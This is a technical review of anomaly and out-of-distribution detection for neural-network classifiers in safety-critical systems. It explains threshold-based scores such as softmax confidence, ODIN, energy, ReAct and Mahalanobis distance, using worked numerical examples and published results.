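# Anomaly detection for neural-network decisions in safety-critical systems: the main approaches, their shared rejection threshold, and where it fails

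## What the detectors look for, and the scoring rule they share

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Engineers train it by fitting these weights to examples. With enough labelled photographs, a network can learn to tell pedestrians from lamp posts, or a healthy retina from a diseased one, without anyone writing down what these look like. Developers use such networks in driving, aviation and robotic surgery, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Anomaly detection here means identifying, while the system runs, individual answers that should not be trusted. The detector is separate software that examines the network's input, internal activity or output, then accepts or rejects the answer.

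Safety engineers used monitors long before they used neural networks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. Engineers cannot write such a rule for a camera image because no formula over pixels picks out a pedestrian, which is why they use a network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules about the values of individual neurons are no better, because those values mean nothing to someone reasoning about the safety of an aircraft. Designers have therefore turned to statistics, recording what is usual for the network and looking for departures from it.

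### How a classifier arrives at an answer

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that choose one answer from a fixed list. An image enters as a long row of numbers, x. Each layer of the network takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Researchers call the numbers that come out of an inner layer, usually the last one before the output, the features, h(x). The output layer then turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit:

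zₖ = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

where wₖ and bₖ are the weights that training has settled on for class k. The last step is the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier chooses the class with the largest pₖ. Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier chooses "car".

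If the logits are instead −8, −9 and −10, the softmax gives exactly the same three numbers, because it depends only on the differences between logits. It compares the listed classes with one another and has no entry for "none of these". An image of a horse or a blank frame will therefore also get scores for car, pedestrian and cyclist that add up to one, and one of the three will be highest. Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* that a trained network produces a score for any input of the right dimensions, whether or not that score is acceptable.

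### The kinds of anomaly

Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. An input can differ from the training data in several ways, and the kind of difference affects whether a detector could find it.

A novel class is a kind of object missing from the network's list of answers. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. It was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban road images with no category for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. Similarly, a diagnostic network without a detector will mistake a disease absent from its training set for one it was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the resulting risk of serious misdiagnosis as a reason for developing detectors.

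Under covariate shift, the objects are familiar but their appearance has changed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same, because a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. Hodge and colleagues mention mundane causes such as a blurred camera, a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, more fog than the designers expected, and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that works in Fahrenheit. In a hospital, a new scanner can have the same effect on X-ray images. In all these cases the input still has a correct label, and the network may still predict it.

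An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the network err. Ferreira and colleagues cite black lines painted on a road so that a car's network takes them for a lane marking. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) cites attacks that manipulated medical networks reading photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and close-up pictures of skin lesions. The alteration is often too small for a person to see.

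Some cases fall between these definitions. An overturned truck belongs to a known class, but its position relative to the road is unlike anything in the training images. A pedestrian in a winter coat is a similar case if all the training images were taken in summer. Ferreira and colleagues call this semantic shift and distinguish it from novel classes, while Dario and colleagues use that term for both. Classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects, the best classifier that Ferreira and colleagues could cite was right on close to 91% of the test images, so it misclassified roughly one in eleven even though the images were not out of distribution. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject those errors as well or only unfamiliar inputs.

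### One number and a threshold

For all this variety, nearly every detector has the same form. It computes a single number for the decision, the score s(x), and compares it with a threshold t:

reject if s(x) < t, accept if s(x) ≥ t

Hasan and colleagues use the same form in their general definition of selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to predict. A confidence function maps each input to a real number, and a threshold t controls how much the system rejects. Raising t makes the detector stricter. Choosing t is a separate problem, and designers often do it before they have seen a real anomaly.

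The scores differ widely. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) tabulate 24 methods with the decision score of each. One method uses the largest softmax probability, another uses the distance from the input's features to the nearest class, and several use the error a second network makes when it tries to reconstruct the input. Some designers instead add a "reject" class to the classifier and decline whenever that class scores highest, so they need no separate threshold. Most of the 76 papers that Hasan and colleagues reviewed, however, compute a metric from the output of an already trained network and apply a threshold to it.

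Two old results in decision theory show that it can be sound to reduce everything about an input to a single score and apply a fixed threshold.

### Why a threshold can be the best possible rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) compares losses to derive a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection, which means handing the case to a person or asking for another image, has a loss of c. The rule also assumes that the system knows the true probability P(k|x) of every class k for each input x.

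If it answers "class k", it is wrong with probability 1 − P(k|x), and since an error costs 1, that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, with expected cost 1 − max P(k|x). Rejecting costs c whatever the input is. So the system should reject exactly when

1 − max P(k|x) > c, that is, when max P(k|x) < 1 − c

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. If an input's leading class has probability 0.85, the expected loss is 0.15 if the system answers and 0.1 if it declines, so it declines. At 0.97, the expected loss from answering falls to 0.03, so it answers. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from an error to the loss from a rejection. If that ratio is 50, the threshold rises to 0.98.

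The rule is optimal in a second sense, because it rejects the fewest inputs of any rule with the same error rate. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated, without checking any labels, from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. For example, the inputs newly rejected when the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.91 each have a 9% to 10% chance of error, so rejecting a hundred of them removes nine or ten errors on average.

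Chow's rule assumes that the true class probabilities are known, but a softmax output is only an estimate of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on remote-sensing images. Chow's rule also assumes that the list of classes is complete, which is the more serious problem for anomaly detection. If a network without a dog class is shown a dog, max P(k|x) has no sensible value, because the true class is not among the classes being compared.

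The second result deals with normal and anomalous inputs directly. Write p(x) for the density of normal inputs, meaning how often inputs like x turn up in normal operation, and q(x) for the density of anomalies. A detector can make two errors: it can reject a normal input or accept an anomaly. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any limit on the first kind of error, the test with the fewest errors of the second kind is a threshold on the ratio

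Λ(x) = p(x) / q(x), reject if Λ(x) < t

The reason is easiest to see as a matter of spending a budget. Each region of input space that the detector rejects costs some false rejections, in proportion to p, and buys some caught anomalies, in proportion to q. To catch the most anomalies for a fixed budget, one starts with the regions where the price p/q is lowest and goes on until the money runs out. Any other rule with the same budget leaves out some cheap region and pays for a dearer one instead, and swapping the two would improve it. (If the budget runs out halfway through a region of equal price, the optimal test rejects part of that region at random.)

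The two results agree. If anomalies make up a share π of all inputs, the probability that x is anomalous is πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)), which falls as Λ(x) rises. A threshold on that probability, as in Chow's rule with the two classes "normal" and "anomalous", is therefore equivalent to a threshold on Λ. A detector needs only one number per input, either Λ(x) or any score that ranks inputs in the same order.

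The designer can at least try to estimate p from millions of normal inputs, but doesn't know q, because anomalies can take any form. Salehi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the whole field to the impossibility of modelling all possible unknown distributions.

One way around this is to use p alone and reject inputs that are rare among normal ones. This in effect assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over input space, and when they aren't, the detector can miss most of them. Suppose a car's camera records clear road in 90% of normal images, roadworks in 8% and tunnels in 2%, while 20% of anomalies occur on clear road, 70% at roadworks and 10% in tunnels. For simplicity, suppose also that the detector sees only which scene it is in, and that the three scenes take up equal room in input space. The ratio p/q is 4.5 for clear road, 0.2 for tunnels and about 0.11 for roadworks, so the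 best test rejects roadworks first, which loses 8% of normal images and catches 70% of anomalies. A threshold on p rejects tunnels first because they are rarest, and this catches only 10% of anomalies. It can reject roadworks only by rejecting tunnels too, which loses 10% of normal images in total. If false rejections are limited to 8%, the threshold on p can't catch more than 10% of anomalies, however much normal data is added.

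### How surveys have mapped the field

By 2020 there were enough proposals for Bulusu and colleagues to write an early survey. They focused on what they call post-hoc detectors, which designers add to an already trained network, and drew two distinctions among them.

Anomalies can be unintentional or intentional. Unintentional anomalies, such as novel classes and other OOD inputs, arise without regard to the network. Intentional ones are adversarial inputs, which an attacker builds against a given network and tries to pass off as normal data. Detectors differ in the data they learn from. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both normal inputs and anomalies. A semi-supervised detector learns from labelled normal inputs and unlabelled data that may contain anomalies, and an unsupervised detector learns from normal inputs only. In Neyman and Pearson's terms, the designer of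 a supervised detector has a sample from one possible anomaly distribution, q, and hopes that future anomalies will resemble it.

In one case from the survey, labelled anomalies helped. Researchers trained a network on handwritten digits and scored each input by the size of the gradients, which measure how strongly the network's weights would have to change to fit its own answer better. They used handwritten letters, small photographs and noise as anomalies. The detector failed on some of these types when it was trained without anomalies, but improved considerably when it was trained on labelled ones. From such cases, Bulusu and colleagues cautiously conclude that supervised detectors usually perform best but may overfit to the anomalies they have seen and do poorly on others, while unsupervised detectors apply more widely but are often less accurate and more sensitive to noise. They base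 this judgement on their reading of the literature, not on a common experiment. They found no semi-supervised detectors for adversarial inputs.

Bulusu and colleagues review seven unsupervised detectors and note that all of them compare an anomaly score with a threshold. The seven have little else in common. One uses the softmax probability, another measures how much an image differs from its reconstruction, and a third estimates how much the prediction would have changed with different training data from the same source. The designers computed the thresholds from normal data alone, and Bulusu and colleagues add that a few out-of-distribution examples, where available, would allow a better choice. Elsewhere in the survey, a semi-supervised detector for bacterial DNA compares a likelihood ratio with a preset threshold, and one detector for adversarial inputs does the same with a measure of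 disagreement between two probability estimates.

The literature has since grown, and *GradPCA* (2025) reports that over 15,000 publications since 2021 mention OOD detection. Surveys divide the methods in several ways. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) groups them by mathematical tool, into methods based on classification, density, distance and reconstruction, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) still uses those four groups. Lu and colleagues instead group methods by the user's access to the model. Training-driven methods change how the network learns, training-agnostic methods use a finished network as it is, and methods built on large pre-trained models form a third category. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) considers a similar practical question, whether a hospital can reuse its existing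 model, must retrain it from scratch, or needs to train a second model alongside it.

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner's 2025 survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, groups monitors by whether they observe the network's inputs, internal representations or outputs, then matches each group to the failures it addresses. In their mapping, internal monitoring covers out-of-distribution (OOD) errors best but often requires a lot of computation. Input monitors work for obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Output monitors are simple but less reliable because the network tends to be confident even when it is wrong. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

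Hodge and colleagues arrange the techniques by stage of development, from specification through data collection and training to operation. They use road signs to show how an input can go wrong at different stages. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data.

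Dario and colleagues' April 2026 classification fits these three signs fairly well. Monitoring of the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for, such as weather or altitude) would cover the Chinese sign. OOD monitoring, which they restrict to unfamiliar inputs within those conditions, would cover the rare one. Out-of-model-scope monitoring looks for inputs that this network gets wrong, wherever they come from, so it would cover the sign the network failed to learn. Dario and colleagues note that the methods for the last two often overlap; they differ in their aim and in how researchers measure success.

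### Measuring a detector's errors

To see how researchers measure success, take ten inputs, five normal and five anomalous, and two imaginary detectors that score them as follows.

| | Scores of the five normal inputs | Scores of the five anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.62 | 0.93, 0.71, 0.55, 0.40, 0.22 |
| Detector B | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.30 | 0.71, 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.22 |

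At a threshold of 0.80, detector A rejects one of the five normal inputs, the one at 0.62, so its false-rejection rate (the share of acceptable decisions that it rejects) is 20%. It accepts one of the five anomalies, the one at 0.93, so its miss rate (the share of unacceptable decisions that it accepts) is also 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 reduces the false-rejection rate to zero but raises the miss rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.94 catches every anomaly but rejects three of the five normal inputs.

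Since each threshold gives a different pair of rates, papers need a way to compare detectors that doesn't depend on the choice of t. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly rejected as the threshold moves. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen anomaly. For detector A, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a normal input and an anomaly. The normal inputs at 0.98 and 0.95 score higher than all five anomalies, those at 0.91 and 0.84 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than three. The normal input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

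Detector B also ranks 21 of its 25 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is also 0.84, but the two detectors would perform very differently in use. At a threshold of 0.80, detector B rejects one normal input and catches all five anomalies. To accept all five normal inputs, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.30, which would let through four of the five anomalies.

For this reason, most papers also report the miss rate at 95% acceptance, meaning the miss rate when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. With only five normal inputs, all five must pass, and the miss rate is then 40% for detector A and 80% for detector B.

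Even accepting 95% of normal images is a lenient target by engineering standards. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the detector would reject a normal image three times every two seconds on average. At a false-rejection rate of 1%, it would still reject one about every three seconds. *TERMon* (2026), a paper on monitoring networks that run on small devices, objects that many published results assume false-positive rates well above 1%, which is more than a safety-critical device of this kind can tolerate. These rates also don't account for how common anomalies are. If one image in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that rejects 5% of normal images will raise about fifty false alarms for each anomaly that occurs, however few anomalies it misses.

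Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses because they disagree about which class is the positive one. In *TERMon* a false positive appears to be a false alarm. Much of the OOD literature treats normal inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepted. That literature abbreviates the miss rate at 95% acceptance of normal inputs as FPR95 or FPR@95 (the false-positive rate at 95% true positives). Switching the positive class doesn't change AUROC, as long as the sign of the score changes too, but it does change FPR95. With anomalies as the positive class, FPR95 would be the share of normal inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of anomalies, which for these ten inputs means all the anomalies. Detector A would then score 60% and detector B 20%, so B would be better under this convention, while A is better when normal inputs are the positive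 class. This report therefore uses "false-rejection rate" and "miss rate" from here on in place of the papers' own labels. Some papers also define scores that are high for anomalies, and the report changes their sign so that a high score always means normal.

### Four views of what to measure

Designers don't know the density of anomalies, so they need a substitute for the ideal ratio, and researchers look for one in four main ways. Some score the network's own output, on the grounds that softmax probabilities or logits tend to look different when the input is strange. Others measure how far the features in one or more earlier layers lie from those that the training data produced. A third group builds a separate model of normal inputs, either by estimating their density or by learning to reconstruct them, and doesn't use the classifier at all. A fourth group thinks ordinary training can't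 produce a good score, so they change the training itself to make the network's uncertainty worth measuring.

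## Scoring by the network's own output: softmax confidence, logits and energy

A classifier already gives its chosen class a probability, and the simplest detector uses that probability as its score:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for later detectors. Its advantages are largely practical. The network already computes this score, so using it doesn't require retraining the network, building a second model or collecting examples of anomalies. The score can also catch ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs.

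Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim that softmax confidence is a trustworthy probability. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a modest difference between logits into a large difference between probabilities, so even meaningless inputs rarely get near-equal class probabilities. A threshold can still separate digits from noise if digits score higher, and they mostly did, with an AUROC of 0.90.

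The same pattern appeared in other tasks. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, separated its own test images from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and its right answers from its wrong ones with 0.93. A classifier trained to judge whether film reviews were positive also reached 0.95 when the anomalies were product reviews. The score did worse on anomalies closer to the training data. The AUROC was 0.75 for newsgroup topics left out of training. It was only 0.61 for a network that had learned to label parts of speech in newspaper articles and was then given blog text, on which its average confidence was 93%.

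### ODIN's temperature and input adjustment

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tried to pull the softmax scores of normal and anomalous images further apart. Their detector, ODIN, first divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature:

pₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An ordinary softmax has T = 1, and Liang and colleagues tried values up to 1,000. At high temperatures all the probabilities approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and the largest one is approximately

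maxₖ pₖ(x; T) ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (K·T)

where z_max is the top logit and z̄ the average logit. The score therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average, while at T = 1 the closest rival matters most. Take the logits (6, 1, 0) and (6, 1.5, −6). The ordinary softmax maxima are 0.991 and 0.989, so the first input looks slightly more normal. Its lead over the average is only 3.7, however, against 5.5 for the second input, so a high temperature reverses the order. (With just two classes, temperature can't change any ranking.)

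ODIN then adjusts the image itself:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the top probability. ODIN moves every pixel a tiny step ε in that direction and recomputes the score. The step tends to raise the scores of normal images more than those of anomalies, which widens the gap between them.

ODIN cut the miss rate at 95% acceptance from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops of other photographs. This is the paper's headline result, and ODIN missed more anomalies in other tests. With a Wide ResNet on the same anomalies, the miss rate fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 82.2% to 44.3% on resized photographs.

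ODIN takes more computation than the baseline because it needs a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass for the adjusted image. Unlike the baseline, it also needs example anomalies for tuning. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each anomaly collection, then tested on the rest of that collection. They report that it made little difference which anomalies they used for tuning. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for ε so that it no longer relies on out-of-distribution images.

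### The level of the logits

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged at any temperature. At temperature 1, for example, the logits (6, 1, 0) and (16, 11, 10) both give a maximum probability of about 0.991. If normal inputs tend to produce higher logits than anomalies, the softmax discards information that could help tell them apart.

The maximum logit keeps it:

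s(x) = maxₖ zₖ

According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), this score came from attempts to explain ODIN. Researchers concluded that high temperatures worked because they brought the softmax score back towards the logits, and then used the logits directly. For the two inputs above, the maximum logits are 6 and 16.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into one number:

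s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

In the physics-inspired terminology they use, the energy is the negative of this sum, so normal inputs have low energy and a high score. The two example inputs score about 6.0 and 16.0. The relation to the earlier scores is exact:

log Σₖ exp(zₖ) = z_max − log maxₖ pₖ

For a confident prediction, the last term is close to zero and the energy score almost equals the maximum logit. The two differ by at most log K, where K is the number of classes (2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand). The difference is largest when all the logits are equal, so an ambiguous prediction can have a higher energy score than a confident one. For example, the logits (6, 6, 6) have an energy score of 7.1, while (6, 1, 0) has 6.0. A softmax threshold would reject (6, 6, 6) first, because each class has a probability of only one third.

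The level of the logits may reflect how familiar an input is, because training raises the energy score on the training images. Suppose a network starts with a logit of 0 for each of ten classes, which gives an energy score of 2.3. The training loss pushes the correct logit up and the other nine down by the same total amount. If the correct logit reaches 9 and the others fall to −1, the energy score is 9.0. What the network has learned may affect the logits less for an input that has little in common with the training images, so its score stays lower. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a softmax maximum of 1.0 for one of its own test images and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

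Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is aligned with the density of the inputs, p(x). Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same function c(x) to every logit would change the energy score by c(x) without changing the predictions or the loss. Whether familiar inputs get higher logits therefore has to be tested, and the answer could vary between types of network.

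On CIFAR-10, the energy score tracked familiarity to some extent. Averaged over six collections of anomalies, the miss rate of a Wide ResNet fell from 51.0% with the softmax maximum to 33.0% with the energy score. ODIN reached 35.7% in the same test, so the energy score did slightly better with nothing to tune. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on pictures of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. With CIFAR-100, the miss rate was still 73.6%, down from 80.4%. In *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), energy scores also separated familiar from unfamiliar user requests better than softmax scores did.

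### Clipping the activations, and what came after

A high energy score can also come from a few abnormally large activations. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so one extreme feature can lift a logit even when the rest of the features are weak. ReAct, a method from 2021, caps each feature at a constant c before computing the logits and the energy score:

h̄ᵢ(x) = min(hᵢ(x), c)

Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A normal input has the features (2, 3, 2) and an unfamiliar one has (0.1, 0.2, 9). Without clipping, the logits are 7 and 9.3, so the unfamiliar input looks more normal. Clipping each feature at c = 3 changes the logits to 7 and 3.3.

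Later methods change the features in other ways. ASH prunes activations, and SCALE rescales them. In 2026, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, turned to a step that all of these had left alone. An image network's last layers produce a small grid of activations for each feature, or channel, and most networks then average each grid into a single number. The grids (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both average to 1, although one is flat and the other has a sharp peak. One version of DAVIS adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average:

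hᵢ = μᵢ + γσᵢ

With γ = 0.5, the flat grid still gives 1, but the peaked one gives about 1.87. The other version replaces the average with the largest activation in the grid. Either way, the designer passes the new features to an existing score, such as energy. Hassan and colleagues chose γ using normal images with added noise as stand-ins for anomalies.

Hassan and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance, averaged over five collections of anomalies. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B a newer one, and Swin-B a transformer. The maximum-logit figures come from another paper that they cite.

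| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.5% | 78.1% | 61.3% |
| ODIN | 54.0% | 77.6% | 85.6% |
| Maximum logit | 58.0% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Energy | 59.1% | 50.3% | 78.5% |
| ReAct | 34.6% | 51.6% | 59.4% |
| SCALE | 24.8% | 49.0% | 97.6% |
| DAVIS, best combination | 22.8% | 39.4% | 37.2% |

On ResNet-50, most of the progress came from changing the features, and the choice between softmax, maximum logit and energy mattered much less. The ranking is very different on Swin-B, where the energy score performs worse than the plain softmax maximum. The softmax maximum has been hard to beat in wider comparisons too. SCALE does worse than guessing on Swin-B, missing more than the 95% of anomalies that a random score would miss at this setting. Its AUROC is 0.285, so an anomaly usually scores higher than a normal image.

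Hassan and colleagues attribute these failures to differences in architecture. Newer networks normalise their activations differently and use smoother activation functions, and their features for normal and anomalous images overlap more. Whatever the cause, an engineer can't assume a score that worked on one network will work on its replacement.

The DAVIS results also call for caution because the table shows the best combination for each network, which favours DAVIS over methods with only one entry. On ResNet-50 that combination uses SCALE, and the improvement over SCALE alone is two percentage points. On ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B it uses the distance to neighbouring training features instead of the logits. That distance alone misses 69.1% of anomalies on Swin-B, so the new features help considerably. In a separate comparison, the recent method AdaSCALE beat DAVIS on ResNet-50 by 4.5 points.

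The same group's *Catalyst* (2026) uses similar statistics but leaves the features alone. It multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from all the channels:

s*(x) = s(x) · Σᵢ min(fᵢ(x), c)

Here fᵢ is the average, standard deviation or maximum of channel i, and the cap c keeps a few extreme channels from dominating the factor. Multiplying by the factor helps if normal images activate the channels more strongly overall than anomalies do. On ResNet-50, averaged over four collections of anomalies, the factor cut the energy score's miss rate from 57.5% to 28.4% and ReAct's from 30.8% to 17.0%. The best earlier method in this test, SCALE, had a miss rate of 21.9%.

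All these gains shrink when anomalies resemble the training classes. On three harder datasets, ResNet-50's average miss rate was 87.1% with the softmax maximum, 87.3% with energy and 82.8% with ReAct. DAVIS lowered it to about 76%. Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. Its designers attribute this to the similarity of the features. Some researchers think the problem is more basic, and that uncertainty about the label is the wrong quantity for finding unfamiliar inputs.

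### Confidence far from the training data

A network can become more confident as inputs move further from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for a large family of networks, those built from linear layers and ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the softmax probability of one class approaches 1.

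The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is just a linear function plus a constant:

z(x) = Vx + a

Each pattern of on and off units has its own V and a, and applies in its own region of input space. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The inputs αx lie on a straight line leading away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, this line can't return to one it has left. It therefore crosses only finitely many boundaries and stays in the same region after the last one.

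In that final region, write vₖ for the row of V that belongs to class k. The lead of class k over class j is

zₖ(αx) − zⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + aₖ − aⱼ

For the class with the largest vₖ·x, this lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Suppose the three values of vₖ·x are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the constants are zero. The top probability is 0.37 at α = 1, 0.67 at α = 10, and above 0.9999 at α = 100. The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical rows in V, and Hein and colleagues consider it very unlikely that normal training would violate this.

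Raising the temperature doesn't help, because dividing the logits by 1,000 only means that the input has to move roughly a thousand times as far before the network reaches the same confidence. ODIN's input adjustment even changes the image to increase the network's confidence.

The theorem is about softmax probabilities, but the same formula shows how the other scores behave. In the final region, the maximum logit grows in proportion to α if the largest vₖ·x is positive and falls in proportion to α if it is negative. The energy score stays within log K of the maximum logit, so it moves in the same direction. If the largest vₖ·x is negative, both scores eventually fall below any threshold and the detector rejects the input. If it is positive, as in the example, the input looks more normal the further away it gets.

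ReAct prevents confidence from growing without limit. If the last features come from ReLU units, they can't be negative, so each clipped feature settles at a value between 0 and c far along the line. The logits then stop changing and the rows of V are all zero, which is the exception the theorem allows. But the limit on the score may still lie above the threshold, so ReAct doesn't guarantee a rejection. Replacing the average activation with the maximum, as DAVIS does, sets no such limit unless the designer also clips the result.

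The softmax maximum also fails on many images within the valid pixel range. A simple range check would catch any input outside it, whatever the detector's score. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply within this range, because real images can't be scaled forever. They scaled up random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the training data, still got a confidence above 95%.

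Another reply is to change the network. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink rapidly with the distance to the training examples:

zₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

In a radial basis function network, all the logits approach zero far from every training example xₗ, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. This keeps the softmax confidence low and stops the maximum logit and the energy score from growing. Hein and colleagues proved this property and called obtaining a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

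They also tried to reduce the problem with a training method, ACET, which shows the network noise images alongside the ordinary ones and penalises confident answers on them. For each noise image, ACET first searches for a nearby version that makes the network most confident, and trains on that. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes, while the error rate on normal images stayed about the same. The network was still overconfident on only 3.4% of the images from the scaling experiment after they were forced back into the valid range, but a network trained on house numbers was overconfident on 50.2%.

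The theorem still applies because the network is still made of ReLU units, so ACET only moves the high confidence further from the training data. It also helps mainly with inputs that look very different from the training images. With the softmax maximum as the score, the CIFAR-10 network's miss rate fell from 78.3% to 11.8% on house numbers but barely changed on CIFAR-100 photographs, from 71.5% to 71.1%.

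## Scoring by internal features: distances, neighbours and recorded activations

The last layer of a classifier turns a long list of features into one logit per class, which discards much of what the network has computed. With 512 features and ten classes, the logits respond to at most ten independent directions of change in the features, so there are at least 502 others in which the features can change by any amount without altering any logit. Suppose a network has only three features, and the third has zero weight for every class. The features (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) then produce identical logits, even if the third feature never rose above 1 on the training images. A score based on the features can separate these two inputs, which would get the same score from any method that uses only the logits.

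Many designers look for anomalies in the inner layers, where an unfamiliar object may cause unusual activity even though the output looks confident. This is possible because some changes in the features don't affect the logits, but there are fewer such changes when there are many classes. With ImageNet's thousand classes and 1,024 features, only 24 independent directions in feature space are certain to have no effect on the logits, although others may have very little. The approach also assumes that anomalies have different features from normal inputs, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

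### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known score of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The designer runs the training images through the finished network and averages the features of each class k to get a mean, μₖ. The next step is to compute one covariance matrix, C, for all classes together. It records how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

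s(x) = −minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Multiplying by C⁻¹ compares each deviation with the normal variation in that direction. Take a class with its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2 from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are therefore 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so the detector would reject (0, 2) first.

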